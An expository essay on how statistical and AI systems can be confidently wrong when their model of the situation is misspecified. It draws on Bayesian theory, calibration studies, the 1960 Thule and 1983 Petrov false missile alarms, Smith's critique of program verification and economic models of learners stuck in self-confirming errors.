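# Teaching AI systems to notice that their model of the situation is wrong

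## Being unsure within a model and having the wrong model

Every system that draws conclusions from observations relies on assumptions about what produced them, and these assumptions form its model of the situation. In a statistical program, the model is a set of equations. In a robot, it may be in the numbers that a neural network learned during training. An AI agent, which acts over many steps and chooses each one based on earlier results, may keep part of its model in working notes. A language model (a neural network trained on text, such as Claude or GPT) is a model in a different sense, and it can get the situation wrong while running exactly as its makers intended.

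A system can be unsure of an answer even when its model of the situation is sound, as when a forecaster who understands the weather well puts the chance of rain at 50%. It can also be sure of an answer because its model is wrong, or "misspecified" in statistical terms. This is harder to detect because the system calculates its uncertainty from the same faulty assumptions. People sometimes notice such errors. A few military officers, for example, have correctly disbelieved warning systems that showed incoming missiles. To do the same, an AI agent would need a kind of doubt that the usual measures of uncertainty leave out.

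### What a model contains

The vocabulary comes from Bayesian statistics, and a coin is enough to introduce it. Suppose that each toss is independent of the others and lands heads with some fixed but unknown chance. That chance is the model's parameter, θ, the adjustable quantity that the data should pin down. The prior is a set of probabilities for the possible values of θ before the first toss. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data y for a given value of θ. Bayes' rule combines the two:

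p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we rescale the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the parameter values given the data. To predict the next toss, we average the predictions under each value of θ, weighting each by that value's posterior probability. This gives the predictive distribution, the probabilities for data not yet seen.

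Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, treat both the prior and the likelihood as parts of the model, so both can be tested. They also stress that Bayes' rule only moves probability among possibilities that had some at the start, so a possibility outside the prior's range never gains any.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) gives the common formal definition of misspecification, under which a model is misspecified if no parameter value θ makes p(x | θ) equal to the true distribution of the data. The paper also counts a wrong prior as misspecification, because it studies neural networks trained in advance on simulated data to produce posteriors. The training set for such a network contains few examples of data that the prior makes unlikely, and in the paper's experiments a wrong prior damaged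 the results just as a wrong likelihood did. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), the prior matters less in ordinary models with a finite number of parameters, because its influence fades as data accumulate.

If the formal definition is taken literally, almost every model is misspecified. Gelman and Shalizi hold that all the models now used in social science are false, and that a fairly moderate amount of data would often be enough to reject any of them. Mayo (2018), in *More Auditing*, goes further and writes that "no useful models are true". The coin model is false of any real coin, because a coin wears down a little with each toss, but people are happy to use it anyway. A working definition therefore has to refer to use. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) defines a misspecified model as one that we would not be happy to act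 on as if it were correct.

### Randomness and ignorance

Writers on uncertainty usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world that no further information would remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that further information could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give 50% to each answer in both cases, but could look up only the meaning of the word.

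Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (due to randomness) or epistemic (due to ignorance) depends on the model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, so what had seemed random would turn out to be ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example from classification in which two groups of data points overlap when plotted by a single feature, so the labels in the overlap look random, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. Borrowing a phrase from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

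Both quantities are therefore forms of within-model uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the possibilities allowed by a model is true, assuming that one of them is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that standard methods ignore whether the set of hypotheses contains a good one at all. Measuring this further doubt would require weighing whole sets of hypotheses against each other, which they regard as impractical. They add that the omission matters little for very flexible learners such as deep neural networks, which can approximate almost any relation, as long as the other assumptions hold. That is a big condition. In their own example, someone may swap the coin for another one between tosses, and then there is no single fixed bias for the computed interval to describe.

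Waegeman has since argued, with two colleagues, that even a flexible model can underestimate its epistemic uncertainty when conditions stay the same as in training. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained a deep ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same data from different random starting points, on an artificial curve. The curve oscillates sharply on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. The usual method treats disagreement among the networks as the epistemic uncertainty and their average noise estimate as the aleatoric. On the left, regularization (devices in training that favour simpler functions) made all the networks miss the curve in much the same way. They therefore disagreed little, and the epistemic estimate was low where the predictions were wrong. The error raised the noise estimate instead,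 because each network learns that estimate from the distance between its predictions and the data, which a systematic miss increases just as noise does. For safety-critical work, Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

Some of the confusion comes from using the same terms differently. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that in physics "the model" usually means the physical theory and the simulated detector, and "epistemic uncertainty" means doubt about those. Machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean doubt about a network's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the field for giving several meanings to "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In particular,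 it says it is misleading to assume that epistemic uncertainty will reliably rise as inputs move away from the training data.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose widening the category of epistemic uncertainty for language models from doubt about the network's weights to any uncertainty an experiment could reduce, such as an ambiguity in a request that one clarifying question would resolve. The broader category covers more of the problems that occur in practice. But the expected reduction is still calculated from the language model's own probabilities, so any error in those probabilities carries over into the estimate.

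### Calibration

One can also ignore the internal calculation and compare confidence with results. Calibration is the agreement between the two. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other figure. This property is weaker than it sounds because, as Dawid notes, a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would have it without knowing anything about tomorrow in particular.

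Calibration is also an average over the conditions in which it was measured. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial images, with a small classifier on top of each. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On clean images this error was between 0.03 and 0.04, and accuracy was about 0.84. When they added the heaviest simulated cloud to the test images, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and the calibration error rose to between 0.32 and 0.82, almost always through overconfidence. One of the sixteen encoders was a baseline with random features that had learned nothing about images. It was as well calibrated as the others on clean images and the worst calibrated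 under the heaviest cloud.

Recalibrating the classifiers did not offset the effect of the cloud. Lehmann and colleagues used the standard method, temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one number to raise or lower its confidence. They fitted that number on 400 clean images per dataset, since a deployed system would have no cloudy images to fit it on.

More encouragingly, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image classifiers stay much better calibrated under changed conditions than older ones do. This seems to be partly because they are underconfident on familiar images, and a change of conditions generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, bringing the two closer together. Their good calibration under changed conditions may therefore be partly due to two errors that happen to offset each other.

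*CALIBER* (2026) describes a way of training language models to give calibrated confidence before and after they reason. The gains carried over from mathematics problems to two other question sets, one on science and one on trivia. On a third set, which the paper treats as a more extreme change, a rival method had lower calibration error in one comparison. Calibration can evidently carry over to some new kinds of question, but the calibration score doesn't show how far.

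### Fifty heads, then fifty tails

Suppose the coin model, with independent tosses and an unknown chance θ of heads, has a uniform prior, which gives every value of θ between 0 and 1 the same weight. The data are 100 tosses, with fifty heads in a row followed by fifty tails. Anyone watching would suspect that a machine was producing the tosses and that its setting changed halfway.

When tosses are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tosses. Each head contributes a factor θ and each tail a factor 1 − θ, so

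p(y | θ) = θ⁵⁰ (1 − θ)⁵⁰

Multiplying by a uniform prior does not change the shape of the likelihood, so after rescaling, the posterior is a Beta(51, 51) distribution. Its centre is 0.5 and its standard deviation is √(0.25/103), or about 0.049, which puts roughly 95% of the probability between 0.40 and 0.60. It seems reasonable to conclude that the coin is close to fair, with some remaining uncertainty that more tosses would reduce.

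The posterior does not depend on the order of the tosses, because the likelihood is a product and its factors can be multiplied in any order. It would be identical for each of the roughly 10²⁹ arrangements of fifty heads and fifty tails, including the well-mixed ones that real coins tend to produce. The predictive distribution is also unaffected by order, so it puts the chance of heads on toss 101 at (50 + 1)/(100 + 2), exactly one half, even though the last fifty tosses were all tails. The aleatoric uncertainty is the even chance on each toss, and the epistemic uncertainty is the spread of 0.049 around it. Neither includes any probability that the tosses depend on each other, because the model has no parameter for that.

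More data from the same source would make the problem worse. If the blocks of fifty continue forever, the posterior narrows around 0.5, and the system becomes increasingly confident in a fair coin that does not exist. Its forecasts still pass the calibration test, since they settle at 50% and half of all tosses come up heads. Dawid points out, for this same model and prior, that simple calibration is a poor test because the forecasts pass whenever the overall frequency of heads settles down.

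Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, explained such cases by separating two kinds of inference. Estimation provisionally assumes the model is true and works out its parameters. Criticism checks whether the data look like what the model would produce. The posterior is all that estimation needs, but Box wrote that it "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model". Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, turn the same separation into practical advice, with Bayes' rule as one step between building a model and checking it. Mayo quotes a remark by the statistician David Cox that, in principle, the data split into a part that informs the parameters and a part left over for judging the model. With the coin, the number of heads informs θ and the order of the flips is left over. Counting the switches between heads and tails is enough to show that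 the model is wrong.

### Noticing, diagnosing and acting

Asking a system to know when its model is wrong conflates three tasks: noticing that the model fails, finding out what is wrong with it, and acting well in the meantime. A system may be able to do one of these but not the others.

In a pest-control case that Mayo retells from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, noticing that a model was wrong and finding out why were separate tasks. Neyman first modelled the spread of moth larvae over a field with the Poisson distribution, which is appropriate if each larva arrives independently of the rest. The counts departed badly from it, which showed that the model was wrong. Dr Beall, an expert on larvae, explained why. A moth lays its eggs in batches and the young larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva is likely to contain several. Neyman then devised a distribution for clustered counts,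 which he knew was also inexact but which was adequate for the problem.

A well-chosen check can help show what is wrong with a model. In Gelman and Shalizi's example of American voting, the first model allowed each state its own general leaning but assumed that income had the same effect on votes everywhere. State-by-state graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that the model did not fit. The repair was to let the effect of income vary by state, and it turned out to be much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In other cases, finding out what is wrong takes much longer. Gelman and Shalizi recall that by the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew from anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, but they did not yet have relativity or quantum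 mechanics to replace it.

It is sometimes necessary to act before finding a better model. Physicists agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are ultimately wrong, if only because the two are incompatible, but they still use both as the best theories available. An automated system likewise needs a way to carry on with a flawed model, or a way to stop. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention two familiar options: refusing or delaying the decision, and taking steps to reduce the uncertainty. Either option needs a trigger, which is usually low confidence. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether classifiers could avoid errors on the cloudy images by setting aside their least confident predictions. They could not, because so many of the wrong predictions came with high confidence.

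## Two false missile alarms and the people who disbelieved them

In the two best-known cases of people overruling a missile warning, the warning systems reported high confidence, so checking for low confidence would not have caught either error. On 5 October 1960, an American radar station mistook echoes from the rising moon for a mass Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the stated certainty of that warning at 99.9%. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles and gave the warning their highest grade of reliability. In both cases, the people on duty knew things that the warning system could not represent.

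### The moon over Thule

The American station stood near Thule, in north-west Greenland, and was the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the US Air Defense Command's official history, the station's four fixed antennas, each larger than a football field, sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Computers would calculate the path of any missile that crossed the beams and predict where it would land, to within about 300 miles. The results went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado.

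The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena but not, as Ray summarizes the requirement, from the moon. Budget limits had also left Thule without a tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Construction of one began only that October.

Thule went into service on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the moonrise triggered alarm level five at NORAD, the highest level at the time. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo takes about 0.03 seconds to return from 2,500 nautical miles away, roughly the limit of Thule's range, and 2.6 seconds to return from the moon. Before the moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent many more pulses, so it can easily match the echo to a recent pulse and place the moon far too close. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the echoes looked exactly like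 those of much nearer missiles on the screens. The system had no category for an echo from beyond its range, just as the coin model had no parameter for tosses that depend on each other.

Accounts differ on why NORAD disbelieved the alarm. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) credits the common sense of people at an informal conference called to assess the threat. International tension was not especially high, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Smith's source was a 1972 book that relied on newspaper stories from December 1960. Ray's explanation is that no predictions of impact followed the alarm. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Defense Department, agrees with Ray and adds that the bomber command also treated the alarm as false.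 Neither history mentions Khrushchev in its account of the alarm.

Both explanations may be true, but they involve different kinds of evidence. Under the system's own model, real missiles would have had impact points, so their absence was a failed prediction. A programmer could have written that check into the software. Khrushchev's whereabouts mattered only to someone who knew, from sources other than radar, that he was abroad and that a government is unlikely to bomb a country its own leader is visiting.

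The size of the supposed attack is also uncertain. Time, reviewing a television dramatization of the night, described more than a hundred objects, while an early press report, *4-Minute Nightmare*, mentions a signal of one missile. Wright notes that some versions describe calm checking and others near panic.

Noticing the error and explaining it were separate steps, as they had been with Neyman's moth larvae. NORAD's staff rejected the warning without knowing its cause. According to Time's article, Brainerd Holmes, an engineer who had led the project, worked out the explanation at home from a description of the signals over the telephone. Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Test equipment and vehicles near the antennas caused some of them. Later, satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans. Engineers found each cause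 only after the system was in use, and each needed its own repair.

### Five launches at Serpukhov-15

The Soviet designers had considered the risk that clouds could look like a missile launch. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that their satellites looked towards the edge of the Earth, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would show up against the blackness of space. At that angle, light reflected by clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air, so it was less likely to resemble a launch. In September 1983, a rare alignment of sunlight, high cloud and satellite orbit caused a false alarm anyway. The model at Thule had left out the moon, while the Soviet model included clouds but treated the problem as solved.

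Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre near Moscow. He described the night thirty years later in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". A minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the computers changed the alert to "missile strike". His instructions were to go by the computer readouts, but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, when nothing had happened, he knew he had been right.

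Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. He told the BBC the alert had seemed suspiciously strong and clear. A detected target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a target could pass them all in the circumstances. In other interviews he said the system was new and he had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive. Five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had.

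Radar operators also told him that they saw no missiles. At first this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. The lack of radar detections began to count against the warning only as time passed.

The checks illustrate how a system can become overconfident. If each of 29 checks stopped half of all false signals, and their errors were independent, only about one false signal in 540 million would get through. But a reflection that resembled a missile in every respect the checks test could pass all of them, and 29 checks would then be little better than one.

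Petrov's part is less clear than the popular story suggests. According to the BBC article, he decided not to report the launches but also telephoned headquarters. Both can be true if he reported a fault instead of an attack, but other accounts disagree about whether he told his superiors at all. He admitted he was never absolutely sure the alarm was false, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the world's survival depended on Petrov. In Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018), he argues that Soviet procedure was to wait and see rather than launch on a warning alone. He thinks a report of an attack would at worst have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces to act. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, thought the danger was greater. He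 believed the leadership, with only minutes to decide, would have retaliated. If Podvig is right, much of the protection came from the procedure, which allowed for a false warning whoever was on duty.

### The odds of an attack

Bayes' rule shows how much each of these grounds for doubt could contribute. After an alert that shows five missiles, the odds of an attack against a false alarm are

P(attack) × P(five missiles | attack) : P(false alarm of this kind)

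Khrushchev's visit to New York would have lowered the prior probability of a Soviet attack in 1960. A strike of only five missiles would be odd, so a real attack was unlikely to produce that warning. The equipment was new, which raised the chance that the system was at fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance that a real attack would show only five missiles was 1 in 100. The chance of both is then 1 in 10 million. If false alarms of this kind occur on one night in a billion, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of an attack. If they occur on one night in 1,000, the odds are 10,000 to 1 against.

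The screen shows the same thing in both calculations. The strike's unusually small size shifts the odds by a factor of 100, but changing the assumed false-alarm rate shifts them by a factor of a million. With these numbers, Petrov's 50-50 estimate corresponds to one false alarm in 10 million nights, or about one in 27,000 years.

No one could have known from experience that a new system was anywhere near that reliable. After 1,000 nights without a false alarm, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate would still be about 3 in 1,000 nights. Any figure like one in a billion must come from the designers' calculations, which depend on their model of what can reach the sensors. If something outside that model can trigger an alarm, the designers can't tell from the calculation how often it will.

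A small doubt about the figure is enough to reverse the conclusion, so an officer can trust the equipment almost completely and still have good reason to disbelieve its warning of an attack. Suppose the officer is 99% sure that the rate is one in a billion but allows a 1% chance that it is one in 1,000. The average rate is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the less likely possibility, and the odds become 100 to 1 against an attack.

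The same calculation would lead an officer to dismiss a real attack by five missiles. Doubt about the system can help an officer decide whether to wait or look for other evidence, but identifying a true alarm requires a source of information that does not share the suspected fault.

### Alarms that all turned out to be false

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a simulated attack as if it were real, and the attack's size would not have helped anyone recognize the false alarm. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reproduces the account of Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States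 had to hit back and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

NORAD's briefers later told a senator that their officers had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. But if Gates's account is right, the man who was about to call the president didn't learn of that doubt for several minutes.

Two more false alerts followed in June 1980, when a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros in messages about missile launches with twos. The warning sensors again showed nothing unusual, so commanders could stand down. In both years the fault was in the computers that passed information on, and the sensors were separate enough to expose it. In 1983 the error came from a sensor, so comparing the display with the satellite data would have made the false alarm look real.

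We can't estimate from these stories how well people judge missile warnings, because all the alarms were false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record as one who weighed the evidence. In much the same way, Dawid's forecaster achieved good calibration by announcing the average frequency of rain every day.

These stories are also a selected sample, since they became famous because people doubted a warning and nothing terrible followed. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, thinks the false alerts could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. It was luck that Khrushchev was in New York during the earlier alarm. Petrov had no comparable reassurance, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before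 and relations with Washington were very tense. Historians cannot vary these circumstances one at a time, but researchers have since put language models in Petrov's position in an experiment.

### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued in 1985 that a mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm the moonrise set off at Thule. Demanding better software is a natural response to such an alarm, and a proof of correctness was the strongest form that demand could take at the time.

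Program verification starts with two formal descriptions, a program that gives the steps a computer should take and a specification that describes the required result but not how to reach it. A proof of correctness shows that any system following the program will satisfy the specification. In Smith's example, a specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Given 14, a program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but the person who wrote the specification wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to exclude the trivial answer.

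That author can repair the specification on seeing the result. The deeper difficulty is that people write both the program and the specification in terms of the same model of the problem. A proof checks the program against the specification, but it does not check either against the world. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". By his account, the Thule program did not fail in terms of its model, but the model was too simple. Designers who had not thought of the moon when they wrote the program would have had no reason to put it in a specification.

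The requirement that Ray describes supports this argument. Even if engineers had proved that the software rejected every meteor and atmospheric effect on their list, the moon would still have set off the alarm.

Smith thought the problem would remain even if designers were more careful. His example is a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but probably doesn't forbid the refrigerator to throw objects across the room when someone opens the door. People reading the contract fill such gaps with common sense, but a program has only what its programmers put into it. Simulation has the same weakness as proof, because programmers also build the simulated world from their model.

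Smith thought verification was still useful because trying to write a proof often exposes confusion in the model. But he put more weight on experience in real conditions, with room for the system to fail. Nobody can test a missile defence that way, so he suggested that treaties should slow weapons systems down. People also reason from partial models, and he thought a person with only seconds to decide on a nuclear strike should worry us as much as a computer would. NORAD's staff and Petrov had some minutes to notice that expected events were not happening.

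### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepts Smith's criticism of program verification but not the conclusion that no proof can cover an event like the moonrise. In *The Moonrise Problem* he sketches a warning system that could handle such surprises even if its engineers hadn't listed them in advance. He imagines a future machine-learning system that predicts many kinds of raw data together, including radar readings, satellite images and newspaper reports, so its evidence would include Khrushchev's visit to New York.

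Engineers could not simply train this system to output "attack" or "no attack". Apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Wentworth considers misleading examples, there are no real cases to learn from. Invented cases would bring back the original problem, because the people inventing them would leave out events they did not foresee, just as the Thule designers left out the moonrise. Wentworth instead proposes looking inside the trained system for a quantity that already represents whether a nuclear exchange has begun, and proving that it is the right one.

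The proposal assumes that the system predicts raw data well even in conditions unlike its training. Wentworth then wants to prove two mathematical properties:

- The system has found a real pattern in the world, one that any better model would have to preserve wherever it had predicted correctly. General relativity, for example, agrees closely with Newton's theory in the conditions where Newton's predictions worked.
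- Many different systems that learn this pattern would represent the relevant quantity separately from everything else. If human brains are among those systems, there is reason to think that the quantity inside the machine matches what people mean by the start of a nuclear exchange.

Wentworth presents these as candidates and allows that the list may be incomplete. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about prediction. A system that could predict radar data well under new conditions would already have coped with the moon, at least as a source of echoes. The proofs would establish which of its internal quantities to connect to the alarm, but not that its predictions were sound. Wentworth is willing to assume good prediction because he thinks an AI system without it is probably not very dangerous yet. That may be reasonable for an AI that might cause harm through its own competence,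 but the Thule station was poor at interpreting an unfamiliar echo and was still dangerous, because nuclear forces depended on its warnings.

He also admits that the human concept might stop working. In his example, vehicles fall into two distinct groups, cars and trucks, until manufacturers introduce many new vehicles of every intermediate kind. A system could predict all of them accurately and still have no correct answer to whether a new one is a car. The concept of "the start of a nuclear exchange" might break down in the same way. Wentworth expects that a system could, in principle, detect that the original pattern had failed, then report an error and call in a human, but his sketch does not describe how it would detect this.

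## What theory says about learners whose model is wrong

Wentworth's warning system would need to detect when its model no longer matched the world. More data won't necessarily reveal the mismatch. The coin model's estimate settled more firmly on a fair coin as the blocks of fifty continued, and statisticians have known since the 1960s that other wrong models can do the same. Economists later studied learners whose own choices determine what they observe, and found errors that can last forever without producing a surprising result.

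### The least wrong answer

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the learner's model allows only 50% or 60%. The odds in favour of 60% typically grow by a factor of about 430 after 100 tosses and 190,000 after 200. The learner ends up almost certain of the wrong rate, 60%, because it is closer than 50% to the true one.

The usual measure of how wrong a prediction is, in this sense, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the true distribution of the data and p_θ is the distribution that the model predicts at the parameter value θ, the divergence is

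D(q ‖ p_θ) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p_θ(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible data y (for continuous data, an integral replaces it). It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For the coin, it is 0.0823 at 50% and 0.0216 at 60%. The difference, 0.0607, is the average amount that each toss adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 60%, so after n tosses the odds have grown by a factor of roughly e^(0.0607n).

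Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the parameter values with the smallest divergence from the truth, among those that the prior allows. If the model is correct, the only such value is the true one. But the posterior also concentrates when the model is wrong, so a learner can't tell from the posterior alone whether its model is wrong.

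*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the standard requirement, that the prior put some weight near the closest distribution, is not enough for the result to hold. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, so even a flexible model is at risk if its prior leaves out the truth.

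### Two clusters

A model assumes that a quantity has one true value, θ, and that an instrument measures it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The instrument returns 100 readings, half at −5 and half at +5. The instrument may be measuring two objects, but the model cannot represent that.

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood:

p(θ | y) ∝ exp(−½ Σ (yᵢ − θ)²) = exp(−½ (2,500 + 100θ²))

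The 2,500 is the sum of the squared distances of the readings from their average, 0. If the model were right, that sum would be close to 100, so a sum of 2,500 is overwhelming evidence that the model is wrong. But the sum contributes the same factor, e^(−1,250), for every value of θ, so rescaling cancels it. This leaves a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. With 10,000 readings split in the same way, the standard deviation falls to 0.01.

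The learner has therefore become very confident in a value that the instrument has never shown. After the first 100 readings, it predicts with 95% probability that the next one will lie between about −2 and +2. It gives a reading as far out as 5 less than one chance in a million, even though every reading so far has been that far out.

The posterior is also too narrow as an estimate of the average reading. If each reading is equally likely to be −5 or +5, the average of 100 readings varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, five times the posterior's. A 95% interval would therefore contain the true average only about 30% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that in large samples, a misspecified posterior's intervals generally have the right centre but can have the wrong width. Statisticians can correct the width with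 a standard formula, but the corrected interval is still centred on a value that no reading ever takes.

Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle if several parameter values are equally close to the truth. Suppose the same model allows only θ = −1 and θ = +1. Each reading at +5 multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e^10, or about 22,000, and each reading at −5 divides them by the same factor. If the readings come in random order, the odds drift back and forth without bound. The learner is nearly certain most of the time, but the value it favours keeps changing. Anyone who kept a record of the learner's past beliefs would at least see these reversals as a sign of trouble.

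### When actions determine the data

So far, the data have been the same whatever the learner did. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to agents who choose actions, observe the consequences and update their beliefs. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, behaviour and belief support each other in two ways:

- The agent's behaviour is the best available, given its belief.
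- The belief puts all its weight on the parameter values closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, counting each action in proportion to how often the agent takes it.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of such agents settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It may also never settle.

One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so a poor first one usually precedes a better one and a good first one usually precedes a worse one. The instructor doesn't realize this and attributes the change to what she said. If she criticizes every below-average performance and praises every above-average one, scores rise by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and fall by 0.8 after praise. She concludes that criticism works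 and begins to criticize some good performances too, although this somewhat hurts her reputation for honesty. Criticizing more performances changes the data she learns from, which changes her estimates. If the reputation loss is 2 points for each standard deviation by which the performance beat the average, then in equilibrium she criticizes about four performances in five.

The instructor could still discover her mistake from her own records. Her model implies that students who do well the first time tend to do well the second time, but a graph of the scores would show no such relation.

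In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's outcomes cannot reveal that its belief is wrong. The belief predicts the correct distribution of outcomes for every action the agent takes, and is wrong only about actions it does not take. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives the example of an overconfident worker whose average output is (effort + ability) × return. The worker's true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but he is sure that his ability is 3 and tries to learn the return from his output. Effort costs him half its square, so the best effort given the true return is 2.

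The worker instead ends up choosing an effort of 1 and believing that the return is 1. His model then predicts an average output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4, which matches the true average of (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. No statistical check on these outputs could reveal the error, however many he collected. But if he tried an effort of 2 for a while, his output would average 6, whereas his model predicts 5.

### Switching to a rival model

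Real people do sometimes give up a model, and Ba's main subject is when they would. Ba's agent starts with one model and keeps a rival in mind. After each outcome, the agent computes

λ = (probability of the data so far under the rival) / (probability under the current model)

where each probability is an average over that model's prior. If λ exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1, the agent switches, and the abandoned model becomes the new rival. Until then, it chooses its actions and updates its beliefs as if the current model were certainly true.

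This rule would quickly help the learner with the two clusters if it had a suitable rival model. One such model expects readings around −5 or +5 with equal probability and the same noise as before. Once the original posterior has settled near 0, each new reading multiplies λ by more than 100,000.

Ba calls a wrong model "globally robust" if, from some starting prior, it has a positive chance of persisting against every possible rival model, including the true one. Ba proved that a model is globally robust exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model has a positive chance of settling into, meaning that after some point the agent takes only the equilibrium's actions.

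To see why the equilibrium is necessary, suppose that the rival is the true model. If the current model kept predicting worse than the truth, λ would grow without limit and eventually pass any threshold. The current model can therefore persist only if it comes to predict perfectly for the actions that the agent keeps taking. The other half of the proof uses the fact that, when data come from a given distribution, the chance that a rival's likelihood ever exceeds α times that distribution's likelihood is at most 1/α. For a threshold of 20, the chance is at most 5%. The bound is nearly the same for a model whose predictions start out almost identical to those of the true model and stay that way.

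Ba illustrates the theorem with an investor who can buy one of several risky assets or a safe one. The return on a risky asset depends on the state of the whole market and on the particular asset. The investor has a fixed and possibly wrong belief about the market, but learns about the asset. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safe asset pays 2%, the market contributes 4%, and an asset's own effect can be anything from −3 to +3 percentage points, but the best available asset has an effect of zero.

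An extreme pessimist who thinks the market contributes −2% expects at most 1% from any risky asset, so he buys the safe asset every time and receives 2%, just as he predicted. A rival model with the correct view of the market also predicts 2% from the safe asset, so λ does not rise. An extreme optimist who thinks the market contributes 8% expects at least 5% from every risky asset, buys one, and earns 4% or less. No permitted value of the asset's own effect can explain that return, and a less optimistic rival model soon fits better. A mild optimist who thinks the market contributes 6% can explain a 4% return by supposing that the asset is poor, and so can keep the wrong view of the market.

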